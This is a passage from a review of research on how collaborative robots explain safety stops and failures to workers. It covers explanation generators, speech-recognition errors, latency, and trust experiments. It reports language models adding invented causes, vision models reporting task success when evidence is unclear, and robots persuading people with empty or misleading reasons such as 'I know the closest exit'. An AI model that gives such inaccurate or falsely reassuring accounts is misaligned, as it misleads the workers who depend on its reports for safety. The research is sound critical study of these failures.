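A robot can also store its knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in its world and how they relate. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, tried this on a laboratory version of an industrial task. A robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal computer-drive cases, and the robot left any case it was unsure about to the person.

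One person did the task with the robot 18 times. For each run, the software recorded the duration, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot had been unsure. It then used logical rules to work out which runs were faster or had fewer moments of uncertainty than others. An existing algorithm turned these facts into text, and a language model shortened it. The most detailed texts shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132, which still takes almost a minute to say.

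The 18 runs gave 153 pairs to compare. A program measured how much vocabulary the shortened texts shared with the originals, but no person judged whether they were correct. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the level of detail. This measure ignores word order, so "Monday's run was faster than Tuesday's" and "Tuesday's run was faster than Monday's" would count as identical. The scores suggest that the shortened texts covered the right topics, but a reversed comparison could have gone unnoticed.

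In one case the model produced 941 words of almost unreadable bullet points, and Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues advise developers to inspect the explanations for their own application. Even a correct answer could puzzle a worker, as in a sample answer where one run "costs 3" with no explanation that the robot was unsure three times. The system compares completed runs and does not explain safety stops.

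### How much detail to give

Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, let users ask for more detail as they need it. Their robot arm had four levels of explanation:

| Level | Detail | Reason given? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little | No | "Error occurred" |
| Medium 1 | Precise | No | The robot cannot put the item on the shelf |
| Medium 2 | Little | Yes | The item is the wrong one; swap it |
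| High | Precise | Yes | The robot cannot reach the item, why not, and where to move it |

The arm sorted cubes by the codes printed on them. The researchers planted two errors, a cube with an unknown code and a cube out of reach. The robot began at the lowest level of explanation, and participants could then ask what was wrong or why. One version of the dialogue answered "why" briefly (medium 2) and the other fully (high). Five of the ten participants fixed the error with the brief version and eight with the full one, a difference that could be due to chance.

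This system was built to give short, fixed replies, and the researchers counted repaired errors without separately testing whether the replies were true. In one questionable reply, the robot gave the camera's view as the reason for a problem when the cube was out of the arm's reach. Its instruction to move the cube inside a square would still have solved the problem.

Starting at the lowest level would be a poor way to explain a safety stop, because "Error occurred" is no more informative than the lamp on the beam carrier.

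A robot that works with the same people for months could leave out what they already know. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, keep a list of the facts that each user has heard. In their best design, a language model first writes a full explanation. Software then searches the list for related facts, and if it finds any, the model shortens the explanation. To allow for forgetting, the software estimates the probability that the user still remembers a fact:

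P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the user last heard the fact, and λ sets how quickly the user forgets.

The tests used simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, with 140 runs for each combination of settings. With the best settings, answers were 39% shorter if the user had heard about the topic a week earlier, but only 2.5% shorter if the topic was new. When the model received the whole list of facts instead of only the related ones, it also shortened answers on new topics by 38%.

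The researchers read 10% of the answers, which would be about 600, and found them truthful. This was an easy test because each prompt contained only the cause and the relevant circumstances. On a working robot, much of the difficulty is finding these in the logs.

One of the hospital topics was how to reset the robot after someone pressed the emergency button. If the software overestimated what a nurse remembered, it could leave out a step the nurse had forgotten. Designers should prevent the software from shortening safety information, however often a user has heard it.

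### Warning about a slowdown in advance

In Ferrari and colleagues' 2024 system, the robot can start the conversation itself when its simulation predicts a long slowdown. The system uses Alexa Conversations, an Amazon dialogue system that predates the current generation of language models, and also recognises gestures. Twelve people tested both this system and an earlier one without predictions, assembling LEGO models while a robot arm passed them parts. The newer system cut task times by 23% and halved the robot's downtime.

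The two systems also handled conversation differently, so the warnings may not account for the whole improvement. Ferrari and colleagues did not measure how often the predictions were right. Accuracy is hard to measure during normal use because a worker who steps aside prevents the predicted slowdown. Researchers could run the simulation without warnings and count how many of the predicted slowdowns happened.

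The robot gives at most one warning for each planned movement. This avoids nagging, but a worker who misses the warning in a noisy hall will not get another.

### Invented causes

The most careful measurements come from *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), which tested explanations on a home-assistance robot. The robot had separate software modules for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizza recipes. HEXAR has a specialised explainer for each module. If a module has failed, HEXAR answers with that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer to match the question.

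The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave all the logs to a single language model, and the other ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers. They staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person refusing to help. They varied the task and the question to get 180 answers from each method. Three of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which method produced them.

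| Result | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included false information | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

In one situation, the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger. The merged answer gave this reason but falsely added that the robot had planned its route wrongly. On a building site, an invented second cause could lead a worker to try to fix something that was not broken.

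All three methods used the same small language model, which can run on a consumer graphics card. A larger current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the full logs, so 28% is not a general error rate for language models. But the extra material often led to false statements, which is a good reason to give the model only relevant facts.

More capable models can still misjudge what a robot has done. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested leading models on controlling a robot and warns that their explanations of failed attempts may not give the true cause. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 systems that interpret images could tell if a robot had completed a task. On 2,197 attempts, the best system reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. A robot carrying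 a beam might, with this bias, tell a worker that the beam was secure when the camera image was unclear.

### Missing constraints and wrong objects

HEXAR missed the true cause in only 3% of its answers, but the researchers defined a single root cause for each situation. The test therefore does not show how HEXAR would explain a situation in which a forklift blocked the robot's view while a worker was also standing too close. The tested version of HEXAR used only one explainer per question, so it could leave out a cause that belonged to another module. Merging all the explainers would be more likely to include both causes, but it produced the most false information.

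For safety stops, the software could avoid this trade-off by taking every failed constraint from the decision trace and requiring the language model's answer to mention each one. The model would then determine only the wording of the reasons.

A robot can also answer about the wrong object or place. HEXAR's rate of false information would include such mistakes without separating them from others. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a related figure, a 13.6% error rate for pointing gestures, from a study in which 12 people and a robot searched for cups and balls. If a worker points and asks, "Can I stand there?", the robot may evaluate a different spot. If its answer names the place, such as "between the pallet and the wall", the worker may notice the mistake.

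### Misheard questions

In the same study, the rate of serious speech recognition errors was 6.4%. The system also misjudged what people were trying to do, such as ask a question or confirm something, 15.1% of the time.

Noise can make speech recognition much worse. *The Talking Robot* (2026) tested Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on computer-generated speech. Whisper got 0.1% of characters wrong without noise, 7.6% when the speech was 5 decibels louder than the noise, 35.8% when they were equally loud, and 89.2% when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speech.

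Other tests were more encouraging. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), when one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away, loud background noise raised the character error rate only from 6.7% to 7.2%. *EBuddy* (2026), which describes a voice interface for industrial machines, cites recent work showing that robots can recognise technical vocabulary reliably in noise.

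Speech recognition accuracy also depends on the equipment and the way people speak. *SigmaCollab* (2025) recorded people working on physical tasks with a computer assistant, and a very small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 20.2% on their speech. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found that four recognisers with similar scores on standard tests differed considerably in harder conditions, including in how much they produced text that nobody had spoken. An integrator would have to test the chosen microphone and software in the actual hall, with the people who work there.

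One misheard word can reverse the meaning of a safety question, as with "What if I step in?" and "What if I step back?" The robot can reduce this risk by repeating the condition in its answer, for example, "If you step back, I will start moving again."

Voice commands carry a greater risk. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) stops when someone says "stop" and stays stopped until the user says "okay". Recognition was 97.9% accurate in a test with 30 commands and three speakers. But people often say "okay" in conversation, so even with perfect recognition, a worker talking to a colleague could release the stop by accident. Requiring a separate manual reset would prevent this.

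### Late answers

Personalised explanations took an average of 3.9 seconds, and the ontology-based ones took roughly 10 to 20 seconds by informal measurement. The robot in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) replied faster in conversation, taking 1.35 seconds on average and at most 4.88, not counting the time to recognise and produce speech.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual character that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites early research suggesting that a pause of about four seconds can break a person's train of thought.

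If the language model responds slowly, its explanation is more likely to be out of date when it arrives, and a nearby worker may give up waiting and approach the robot. The robot could avoid much of these problems by playing a fixed warning immediately, such as "Stay clear, I may start again", while the language model prepares the explanation.

### Templates, constrained phrasing and free generation

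A template is a fixed sentence with gaps for facts, such as "I stopped because [object] is [distance] away." The explanation will be wrong if those facts are wrong, but the template cannot add a cause that was not supplied. In free generation, a language model writes the whole answer.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared the two methods in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025). The explanations concerned computer decisions about loans and diabetes risk, not robots' decisions. Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated answers to 20 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, although not everyone rated every answer.

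| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the conversation | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Useful | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factually correct | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both experts and laypeople found the language model's answers more fluent and useful than the templates. The experts rated the templates more accurate, but the laypeople's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Raters within each group barely agreed on accuracy, so the average ratings are a weak measure of how many answers were wrong.

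The experts' accuracy ratings depended heavily on the type of information being explained. When the model rephrased written background information, they rated it as accurate as the template. When it explained a chart of which factors had influenced a decision, they rated it 2.35 and the template 4.55. The model sometimes misread which direction on the chart was favourable, although the prompt had explained it. For counterfactual explanations, the model was rated 3.68 and the template 4.49. A decision trace consists largely of numbers and limits, and workers will ask "what if" questions, so safety explanations resemble the types that the model handled less well. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but this one made them despite an instruction not to invent anything.

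Constrained phrasing is a compromise in which software determines the facts to include and a language model words them. The ontology-based system works this way, but it doesn't check that the reworded text still states the same facts. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes such a check, in which software tries to reconstruct the original facts from the finished text and accepts the text only if the reconstructed facts match the originals.

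For example, suppose the trace contains two failed constraints, a distance of 1.2 metres and a visibility score of 0.52, and the model writes, "I stopped because you are too close." The facts reconstructed from this sentence include only the distance, so the software rejects it. The software would also reject a sentence that invented a third cause. This check needs structured facts that a program can compare, so it works for decision traces but not for open-ended conversation. If a language model does the reconstruction, its own error could hide the error in the explanation. A template would be a sensible fallback when a sentence is rejected.

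These methods are difficult to compare across studies because experiments and measures vary widely, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 86 studies of robots that use language models. Checking each factual claim separately can make results more comparable. The lunar rover project measures the share of claims in an answer that the data support. It uses a language model to judge the claims and compares the model's verdicts with human labels for 50 questions.

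Testers would also have to count what a safety explanation leaves out. "I stopped because you are too close" would score 100% for supported claims even if it failed to mention that the forklift was still blocking the robot's view.

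## Surveys and experiments on explaining stops and failures

Even a true and complete explanation may not change what the listener does next. Many experiments measure only how people feel about the robot afterwards, not whether the explanation helped them deal with the problem. Most of the surveys and experiments cover robots that fail at a task, such as picking up a cup, and very few involve a robot stopping to protect someone.

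### When people want an explanation

For *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) ran an online experiment in which 372 people watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but the viewers did not know this. The robot either did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and kept moving its arm towards it. Each version came with and without a shake of the head.

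People wanted an explanation in all six versions. When asked why, they most often said that the robot had not done what they expected (98 people), and 82 wanted to confirm that it was capable of the task and would do it correctly. Fewer people wanted to do something about the problem. Of these, 43 wanted to repair the robot or have it repaired, and 21 wanted to correct their own behaviour so that the robot would work. These smaller groups matter most for safety, because someone who wants to fix a halted robot is likely to walk up to it.

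*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) covers a wider range of situations. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors and facing tasks they could not do, then indicated whether and how the robot should communicate. An explanation of why something had happened was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot was working normally. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. People's general attitude to robots did not predict what they wanted, so a robot on a building site probably does not need much information about a visitor before deciding whether to explain.

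A protective stop is hard to place in this scheme. A robot that halts because a forklift has blocked its sensors is working normally from its designers' point of view, but it looks broken to a worker who did not see the forklift.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the more a kitchen-cleaning robot's action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. By that measure, the worker who watched the forklift drive past may need no explanation, while a colleague at the other end of the beam does. In *When, What, and How to Explain?*, Wachowiak reports that users also want to know more when a robot is uncertain about a decision. He is exploring whether a robot could detect confusion from people's eye movements and explain itself before anyone asks.

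Surprise is an unreliable sign of danger, though. A worker who wrongly believes the robot has finished its task will not be surprised that it is standing still, so they will not ask why.

### What people want to hear

Participants in the kitchen study preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances that had influenced its decision. For mobile robots, *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024) reports high ratings for explanations that named a constraint and poor ratings for apologetic ones. A robot makes a safety stop because a constraint has failed, so "Something is blocking my view" is probably a better message than "Sorry for the delay".

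People also differ in how they expect a robot to describe what it has perceived. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) distinguishes statements of fact, such as "The fridge was empty", from statements about the robot's perception, such as "The robot noticed the fuel tank was low". When a robot explains a stop, the second form is safer because it allows for the possibility of a sensor error.

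Surveys cover one event at a time, whereas people who work together talk continuously. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of such talk in a simulated emergency. Teams of two to four people had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a collection area. Each person had a sensor that sometimes misjudged whether an object was dangerous, and some objects were too heavy for one person, so the teams had good reasons to talk. They sent 2,607 text messages in 20 sessions, and four researchers labelled 1,000 of them.

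Roig Vilamala and colleagues conclude that most messages related to explanation sought clarification of decisions or actions, but the labels support a weaker conclusion. The clarification category includes sensor reports that participants could send by pressing a button, and these were the most common messages overall. Messages about what someone was doing were also frequent, but there was no message that at least three of the four researchers labelled as asking for or giving a reason for an action.

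So these teammates seldom discussed reasons explicitly, but shared readings and plans and left the others to work out the reasons. The automatic reports also included the probability that a reading was correct. A robot that regularly announced what it had detected and what it was about to do might therefore answer many "why?" questions before anyone asked them. However, all the participants were human, so people might not talk to a robot in the same way.

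Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects (a correlation of −0.28), but a larger share of what they collected was dangerous (0.30). The number of dangerous objects they collected was almost unrelated to how many messages they sent (0.05). Correlations this weak could easily arise by chance in 20 sessions. If they are real, talking slowed the teams down but made them more accurate, which would be a worthwhile tradeoff for people working near a hazard such as a moving steel beam.

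### When a robot does something else instead

A robot that cannot do what someone asked may choose an alternative. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, gave 162 people online one of six short stories about a household robot in this position. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household has told it to keep the counter clear. The robot puts them on the table. Each participant judged four versions of their story:

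| What the robot did and said | Found the action appropriate | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing and gave no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Acted, and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Acted, and explained the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Acted, and explained both the conflict and its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Ratings of trust and satisfaction also rose. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that which version of the story participants read accounted for about a third of the variation in trust, after allowing for differences between people. The effects are large, but they describe opinions about a story. Some participants may not have read closely, since 13.5% found the explanation helpful when the robot had not given one.

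The robot took an alternative action in all of the last three versions, yet the share of people who found it appropriate rose from 47.5% to 76.5% as the explanation became fuller. This is reassuring if the action was sensible, but a good explanation could also make people accept an action they should have questioned.

In one story, a robot could not walk the dogs. In some versions it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of responses to those versions called this inappropriate. In a follow-up study by Lee and colleagues, 24 people spoke to a real robot about similar stories. Seven of the eight who discussed safety risks described them as severe, and five thought the robot should not improvise in such cases. One of them explained, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens."

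People who know there is a danger may therefore welcome a stop. In the beam carrier example, however, the worker may not know what the danger is, or whether there is one.

### Finding a fault and choosing a remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether explanations help people without technical training work out what has gone wrong. Their 70 online participants saw animated snapshots of a simulated robot trying to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each participant identified the cause and a remedy for six failures without help, then did the same for 12 more, either with one of four types of explanation or again without help.

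The simplest explanation, "Robot could not find the object," gave only the failed action. The others added the cause (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy improved between the two sets of failures.

People who were told why the robot failed improved more at identifying the cause than people who were told only which action failed or were given no explanation. Which explanation people received, if any, accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in improvement. This result is partly circular, because people who have heard the cause should be able to report it. People who had heard the cause also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation, which is more informative because the explanations did not mention remedies.

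The explanation that gave both the cause and the last completed step worked best overall. Its advantage over no explanation was clearest for internal faults, which an onlooker cannot see. Similarly, in the 24-person study by Xu, Collenette and colleagues, dialogue helped most when the alternative contained no useful information. A blocked scanner on a building site is similar, because the worker can see the forklift but not how it affects the robot's view.

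In a second experiment with 41 people, a small neural network generated the explanations for failures in an office that it had not encountered in training. People did about as well with these as with hand-written ones, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The ten trained networks gave exactly the right explanation about 82% of the time on average, and Das and colleagues used the best one. A similar error rate would be hard to accept if someone relied on the explanation to decide where to stand.

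### Helping a robot fill a shelf

The next step was to test the same types of explanation with a real robot. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot. Each helped a two-armed Baxter robot put 16 objects on a shelf over four rounds. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* describes the design of the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

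The robot failed to pick up, carry or correctly place nine of the objects. It then shook its head, gave a spoken explanation and asked for help. Some participants heard the same level of explanation in every round, while others heard explanations that became shorter.

The level of explanation mattered most when an object belonged on the lower shelf, which the robot could not reach. The table covers people who received the same level of explanation throughout, and shows how often they put the object in the right place in the last two rounds.

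| Level | What the robot said | Success in each of the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It could not place the object; place it for me | 2 of 11 both times |
| Medium | It could not reach the destination; can you place the object for me? | 4 of 11 and 5 of 11 |
| High | It could carry the object but not reach the destination; can you place it on the part of the shelf I can't reach? | 8 of 11 both times |

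People who heard the short version mostly understood to put the object on the shelf, but they may have missed that it belonged on the lower shelf. The same difference appeared in the first round, when 2 of 11 people succeeded with a low-level explanation and 20 of 33 with a high-level one.

This is some of the best evidence that a robot's words can change what people do. However, the high-level version also gave a better instruction by telling people where to put the object. The medium version gave the cause without the location, and its results were in between. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing the reason from the effect of knowing what to do. A safety dialogue would need both the reason and the instruction, as in "A forklift is blocking my view, so stay behind the yellow line until it has gone."

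More detail did not always help. When the robot could not pick up an object, everyone handled the failure successfully whatever the robot said, presumably because the problem was easy to see. When the robot could not carry an object in the first round, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the low-level explanation, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the high one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people if it does not point to a solution. With only 11 people in each of the smaller groups, the lower success rate with the medium explanation may also be partly chance.

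Participants' satisfaction with the explanations in the first round did not differ significantly between the levels, although their success did. A developer who relied on a satisfaction questionnaire would have concluded that the short explanation was good enough.

The results for shrinking explanations are less clear, because the paper's tables and text seem to disagree about which figures belong to the third round and which to the fourth. According to the text, people who had heard a full explanation at the start did fairly well with a short one later, but success fell again when the robot stopped speaking and only gestured. This supports the earlier caution about robots that leave out what they assume a user remembers.

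### Freezes, misplaced pieces and failed grasps

Research since 2025 has looked more closely at what happens when a robot fails repeatedly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports a study of 54 people, mostly students and university staff, none of whom had experience working with robots. Each person took turns with a one-armed robot to complete six puzzles made of large geometric pieces. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one.

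The robot either ignored the mistake, said that something might have gone wrong and invited the participant to fix it, or named the mistake and apologised. If it named a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, it also corrected the mistake itself.

Participants' average trust in the robot was 6.66 out of 7 before its first failure and 5.69 after it. For misplaced pieces and failed grasps, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. When it said nothing, some were unsure how to continue, and one said, "I didn't know what I should do next."

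When the robot froze, by contrast, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference to trust or to how intelligent the robot seemed. Many people thought the robot was processing during the pause. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that acknowledging the freeze may even have lowered trust by drawing attention to a failure people had barely noticed, but their statistical comparison does not establish this.

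A freeze is the closest any of these experiments comes to a protective stop, but the result does not show that robots can leave their stops unexplained. The robot spoke only after it had started moving again, and gave only unspecified "technical issues" as the reason. The participants had nothing to fix and were in no danger. A worker beside a halted beam, however, needs to hear the reason during the stop and may have to decide whether to move away.

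The vague statement that something might have gone wrong produced about as much trust as an exact account of the mistake, with no significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research led by LeMasurier in which specific explanations restored trust better than general admissions, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the result is worrying, because a company that adjusted its robot's explanations to maximise trust ratings might find little reason to make them precise.

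The order of the failures also affected how intelligent the robot seemed. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated it lower than people who had seen the same kind twice, but the difference had disappeared by the third failure. A robot that stops for a forklift, then dust, then a passer-by may similarly seem unreliable, even if each stop was justified. Explanations could correct that impression by showing that every stop had a cause outside the robot.

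The experiment's main results are ratings of trust and intelligence. It did not measure whether participants checked the robot's work more carefully or intervened at the right moment.

### Friendly robots and believable reasons

The way a robot talks can also make people trust it more without helping them work any better with it. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people solved a detective puzzle with a small talking robot. One version of the robot answered questions and checked in briefly. The other also offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and suggested what to try next.

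Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, those with the responsive robot rated it 67 out of 100 on a trust scale for industrial robots, while those with the neutral robot rated it 39. The difference was smaller on a second trust scale, 77 against 59. Average accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

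The responsive robot gave more useful guidance as well as more encouragement, so the extra trust may not have come from friendliness alone. In five further sessions, speech recognition failed so often that the conversation broke down. When Heron and Lau included those sessions, the estimated effect on trust shrank to about 7 points and could have been zero. The study did not test explanations of failures, but it shows why researchers need to measure a robot's manner and its reliability separately, since a worker might take a kind tone as a sign that the robot reliably tracks where everyone is standing.

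The content of a reason can also affect trust by making the reason more or less believable. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 people a picture and a short story in which a person or a robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the plausibility of this explanation at 5.45 when it came from a person and 2.75 when it came from a robot.

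People who found the statement less plausible suspected bad intentions more strongly, trusted the speaker less and were less willing to eat the cookie. But the researchers measured plausibility and did not vary it independently, so the distrust may have come first and made the statement seem less plausible.

A cookie is very different from a steel beam, but true safety explanations can also sound implausible. For example, a robot might say "You are too close" to a worker standing still a metre away. A simpler but false reason might be easier to believe. Designers should therefore test whether workers find the true reason credible and, if they do not, explain it better. Separate experiments have tested whether a plausible explanation leads people to trust a robot that does not deserve it.

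### Gestures, projections and timing

A robot can also use movement to show that something is wrong, but people may misunderstand it. In the cup experiment that Han and Yanco report, viewers thought the robot's headshake meant that it was refusing to obey, when it was meant to show that the robot could not do the task. Viewers also could not tell what the repeated arm movements meant. On a building site, a gesture that looks like a refusal might prompt someone to override the robot.

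In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, Ngo (2024) repeated part of that work in person, with a Fetch robot that moved blocks from a table to a tray. The robot always looked at the block it had failed to handle. It could also move its arm, project an image onto the table or say what was wrong. People rated speech as closest to how a person would explain the failure, and the projected image had about the same effect as the gestures. These are judgements about the explanations and do not show which method helped people solve the problem fastest.

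Unlike speech, a projected image can also mark the area a robot is about to enter so that everyone nearby can see it.

The timing of a signal can matter as much as its form. In *The relevance of signal timing in human-robot collaborative manipulation*, Cini, Banfi and colleagues (2021) studied people moving objects while a robot signalled its intentions to them. A signal that came when a person was about to pick up an object disturbed their movement and drew their gaze away. According to a summary by the technology site Rocking Robots, it also made people less efficient at the task. The interference disappeared when the signal came shortly after the person picked up the object.

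This is a measure of what people did, unlike a trust rating. The result suggests a robot should wait for a suitable moment before giving an explanation that is not urgent, such as why it slowed down a minute ago. It should still give warnings immediately, then explain the reasons once the worker has put down whatever they are holding. Researchers would have to test this with spoken explanations, because listening to a sentence takes longer than noticing a cue and may interfere for longer.

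### Why these results are hard to apply to a protective stop

None of the experiments with failing robots tested a protective stop. Das and colleagues, Khanna and colleagues, and Tabatabaei and colleagues all studied robots that needed help or made mistakes. The right response to such failures is usually to hand over an object, move it or put it back, whereas after a protective stop it is often to stay away. An explanation that makes people quicker to help could therefore be useful after a failure but hazardous after a protective stop.

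The participants also differ from the people who would use such a robot at work. Khanna and colleagues accepted only people who had never physically collaborated with robots, and Das and colleagues excluded anyone who identified every fault without help. Experienced workers may need less explanation because they recognise the common causes of a stop. They may also have habits that a robot's brief explanation would not change, such as walking up to any machine that has been still for more than a minute.

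No experiment in this group measured the risk of injury. Researchers cannot expose volunteers to a moving beam, and Tabatabaei and colleagues had to choose failures that could not hurt anyone. But researchers could use a virtual building site or a lightweight foam beam to measure behaviour that comes before an injury, such as how close people come to the stopped robot, whether they are in its path when it restarts and whether they look at it before crossing.

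Such an experiment would need to compare a robot that explains itself with both a robot that shows only "Safety Stop" and a fixed sign that says "This robot may restart by itself". The explanations will probably work better than "Safety Stop" alone, but the sign might do just as well and would be much easier to build. The experiment would also have to include stops with two causes and some wrong or late answers from the robot, because workers will encounter those too.

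Moving some of this research out of the laboratory would help. Love, Andriella and Alenyà point out in *What Would I Do If...?* that most studies of robot explanations take place in controlled settings, often with hand-picked explanations. They instead tested automatically generated counterfactual explanations in a public setting. A factory could run a similar test by adding explanations to one of two comparable robot cells and recording how often people enter each cell during a stop, restart the robot too early or tamper with a sensor.

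## Experiments on explanations and misplaced trust

An explanation can make a worker less safe by persuading them to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, people decide whether to follow a robot out of a building in an emergency, or whether to accept a computer program's answer to a question. Researchers can deliberately make the robot or program wrong and count how many people follow it.

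### Following a robot through smoke

People may rely on a robot too much even when it explains nothing. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports an experiment in which a robot led 26 people to a room, guiding half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

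In further tests, an experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. When it pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the researchers' doubts. Participants may have sensed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. If so, they trusted the experimenter more than the robot.

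### Reasons with little or no information

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are more likely to follow a robot in an emergency if it gives a reason. They recruited 240 people online to walk through a simulated office. A robot led them to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. An emergency then began, with a countdown on the screen. A crowd ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right and displayed one of four messages.

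| Robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" has the form of a reason but tells people nothing new. Nayyar and colleagues took the idea of an empty reason from 1970s research, in which people complied more readily with a request that came with one.

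They conclude in their summary that explanations make people more likely to follow the robot even when the messages are uninformative, but their statistics support a narrower claim. Neither the plain request nor the empty reason produced a significant increase over no message, as the paper's conclusion acknowledges, whereas the "emergency robot" and "closest exit" messages did. The comparison with no message is also less reliable than the others, because the no-message group came from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

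Still, the two successful messages are worrying. With "I am an emergency robot", the robot claimed authority but gave no information about the route. "I know the closest exit" was about the route and was the most persuasive message, but it was misleading because both exits were equally far away. Participants could not check it, and they had just seen the robot guide them badly. Following the robot did them no harm in the simulation, so the experiment shows that a reason can persuade people but does not show that it can lead to injury.

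In a second experiment with 120 people, the robot gave either the short "closest exit" message or a long one about the emergency, its training and its camera. The long message persuaded no more people (39% versus 42%) and added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) recommends that evacuation robots avoid question-and-answer sessions and lengthy explanations. The same advice would apply to a robot warning a worker who is already in the path of a moving beam.

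### Wrong reasons for correct advice

A robot may be right to stop but give the wrong reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied a similar mismatch by asking 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Each person classified 12 photographs, then six more without help. One group worked alone throughout. The others received advice from a language model on the first 12. This advice was always correct, but it came with no explanation, a correct one, or one that did not fit the advice, such as a description of a different style's features.

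| Help with the first 12 photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| Advice only | 88% | 65% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 93% | 73% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86% | 63% |

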